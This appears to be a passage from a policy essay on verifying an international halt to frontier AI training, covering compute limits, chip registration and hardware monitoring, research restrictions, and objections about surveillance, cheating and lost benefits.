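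If the model could do AI research, someone could also use it to look for more efficient methods without training anything large. This is another reason Barnett wants governments to act before such a model exists. He argues that uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to act early, though it also makes it hard to show that any particular year is too late.

### Lowering the limits and gathering the chips

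The simplest response to more efficient training is to lower the limits. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow this far more quickly than California's law could be changed. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments on its council approved it.

Lowering the training limit mostly means more paperwork for developers that inspectors already watch, but lowering the chip limit means finding more clusters. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 in two years. If research continued as before, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in those two years at a rate of threefold a year, or 400-fold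 at a rate of 20-fold a year.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s and doubt it could go much lower. Few private individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, but many own a gaming card. If one gaming card became enough to train a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. They doubt this would work and also consider it morally undesirable.

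Moving chips into monitored facilities would make the search easier. Owners could still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are, while clusters below 1,000 H100s would usually have to move. Governments could also buy chips from owners who didn't want to keep them under those conditions.

Some of this could start before any agreement. Barnett wants governments to encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, to require new chips to report their location securely, and to keep the machines that make advanced chips in a few countries. These steps would cost much less than a halt and would help even a government that only wanted to enforce its export controls. But they wouldn't affect chips that people already own, so they become less useful with every year of delay.

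Even after the chips are gathered, someone has to check what they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 technical ways of monitoring or controlling chips and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

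That adds up to between five and a half and eight years. At a factor of 3, a scheme that misses clusters of up to 100 chips wouldn't last that long. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that once the mechanisms are developed, engineers could add them to existing chips within one or two years. Until then, human inspectors would have to stay on site, and if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

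Some rules for developers that governments already know about don't depend on FLOP. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring American companies to spend perhaps 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else, including research on more capable models. Officials would measure capabilities directly and adjust the percentages. Better training methods erode a FLOP limit but wouldn't make these rules obsolete, and the rules might slow the search for such methods. But auditors have to work inside the company, so the approach can't reach a hidden project.

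### Would limits on compute slow the research?

If efficiency research needs large clusters, a compute limit might slow it without a ban on particular topics. But a cap of eight H100s would have stopped only about half of the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Barnett studied.

Important innovations can come from small experiments. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of the nine needed many chips for a short test.

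These figures could be too high or too low. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he left out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method also works in large models. A cap might therefore have blocked more than half. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and concentrate on methods that suit small models, which are the methods a hidden project would want most.

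The study also covers only pretraining in two families of open models, so it leaves out reasoning training and companies' secret methods. Caps may become more effective with time. If the compute used in experiments keeps growing at its past rate, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues' limits would then stop many innovations, but plenty of those that need less compute would remain possible.

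Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably won't slow progress dramatically. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues think authorities could enforce this because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and protect anyone who reported a violation. If many of them suddenly left for an unknown employer, another government might notice.

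Many more people could make a smaller improvement. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and several million have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Progress in data is particularly hard to police, because a better way to filter medical text may also be a better way to filter everything else. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem, because interviews with human researchers would reveal little about a project in which AI did most of the work. AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their own work.

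A partial ban could still be worthwhile, because it could stop open publication, funding and teaching, and most researchers would obey the law. Lowering g from 10 to 3 would roughly double how long a monitoring scheme lasts, even if some secret research continued. But Scher and colleagues caution that another breakthrough as large as the transformer could come with little warning, and a partial ban might not prevent it.

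### Intrusion, cheating and lost benefits

Critics can reasonably object that this system would give governments dangerous powers to track chips, question scientists and decide which ideas people may study. An authoritarian government could use them against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To limit abuse, they propose narrow rules and shared international control.

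Their reply is stronger for large clusters than for small ones. Watching a few hundred data centres is a lot like regulating any other dangerous industry. Watching every owner of 16 chips is more intrusive, and watching every owner of a single chip would no longer resemble industrial regulation. Efficiency progress pushes governments toward monitoring smaller owners, so anyone who supports monitoring but dislikes surveillance has a reason to favour acting early or restricting some research. Someone who also objects to research bans may have to accept that monitoring will work only for a while.

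Another objection is that countries will cheat. Scher and colleagues would let each side use its own spies and satellites, offer asylum to whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their distrust. But missiles are easier to count than chips, and governments would be reluctant to open military data centres to a rival.

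Supporters of Plan A, a proposed verified deal between the United States and China, are more optimistic. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the monitoring hardware would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. On their view, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects.

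One per cent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000, or seven times as many as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs over 100 days. The risk depends on how many of them one group could gather without anyone noticing. The argument about keeping pace applies only while the open projects are still advancing. Under a halt, a covert project only has to reach a fixed level.

The agreement would also have to work much better than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, which most people still consider a success. They think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as bad as a nuclear war. Their agreement therefore allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on a country that breaks the rules. That threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could also start a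 war.

The last objection is that a halt would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, including new medicines and faster science. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that investors would lose money and America would lose its lead. They reply that people could keep using today's models, that the technical body could exempt safe projects even above the training limit, and that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting these losses.

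If the chance is 10 per cent, that reply is hard to reject. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could reasonably think decades without better AI would do more harm. They might still support tracking chips now, because it costs little and keeps a halt possible if the evidence of danger grows. Restricting research early is harder to justify to a sceptic, because it would give up some of the benefits before anyone knew whether the danger was real.
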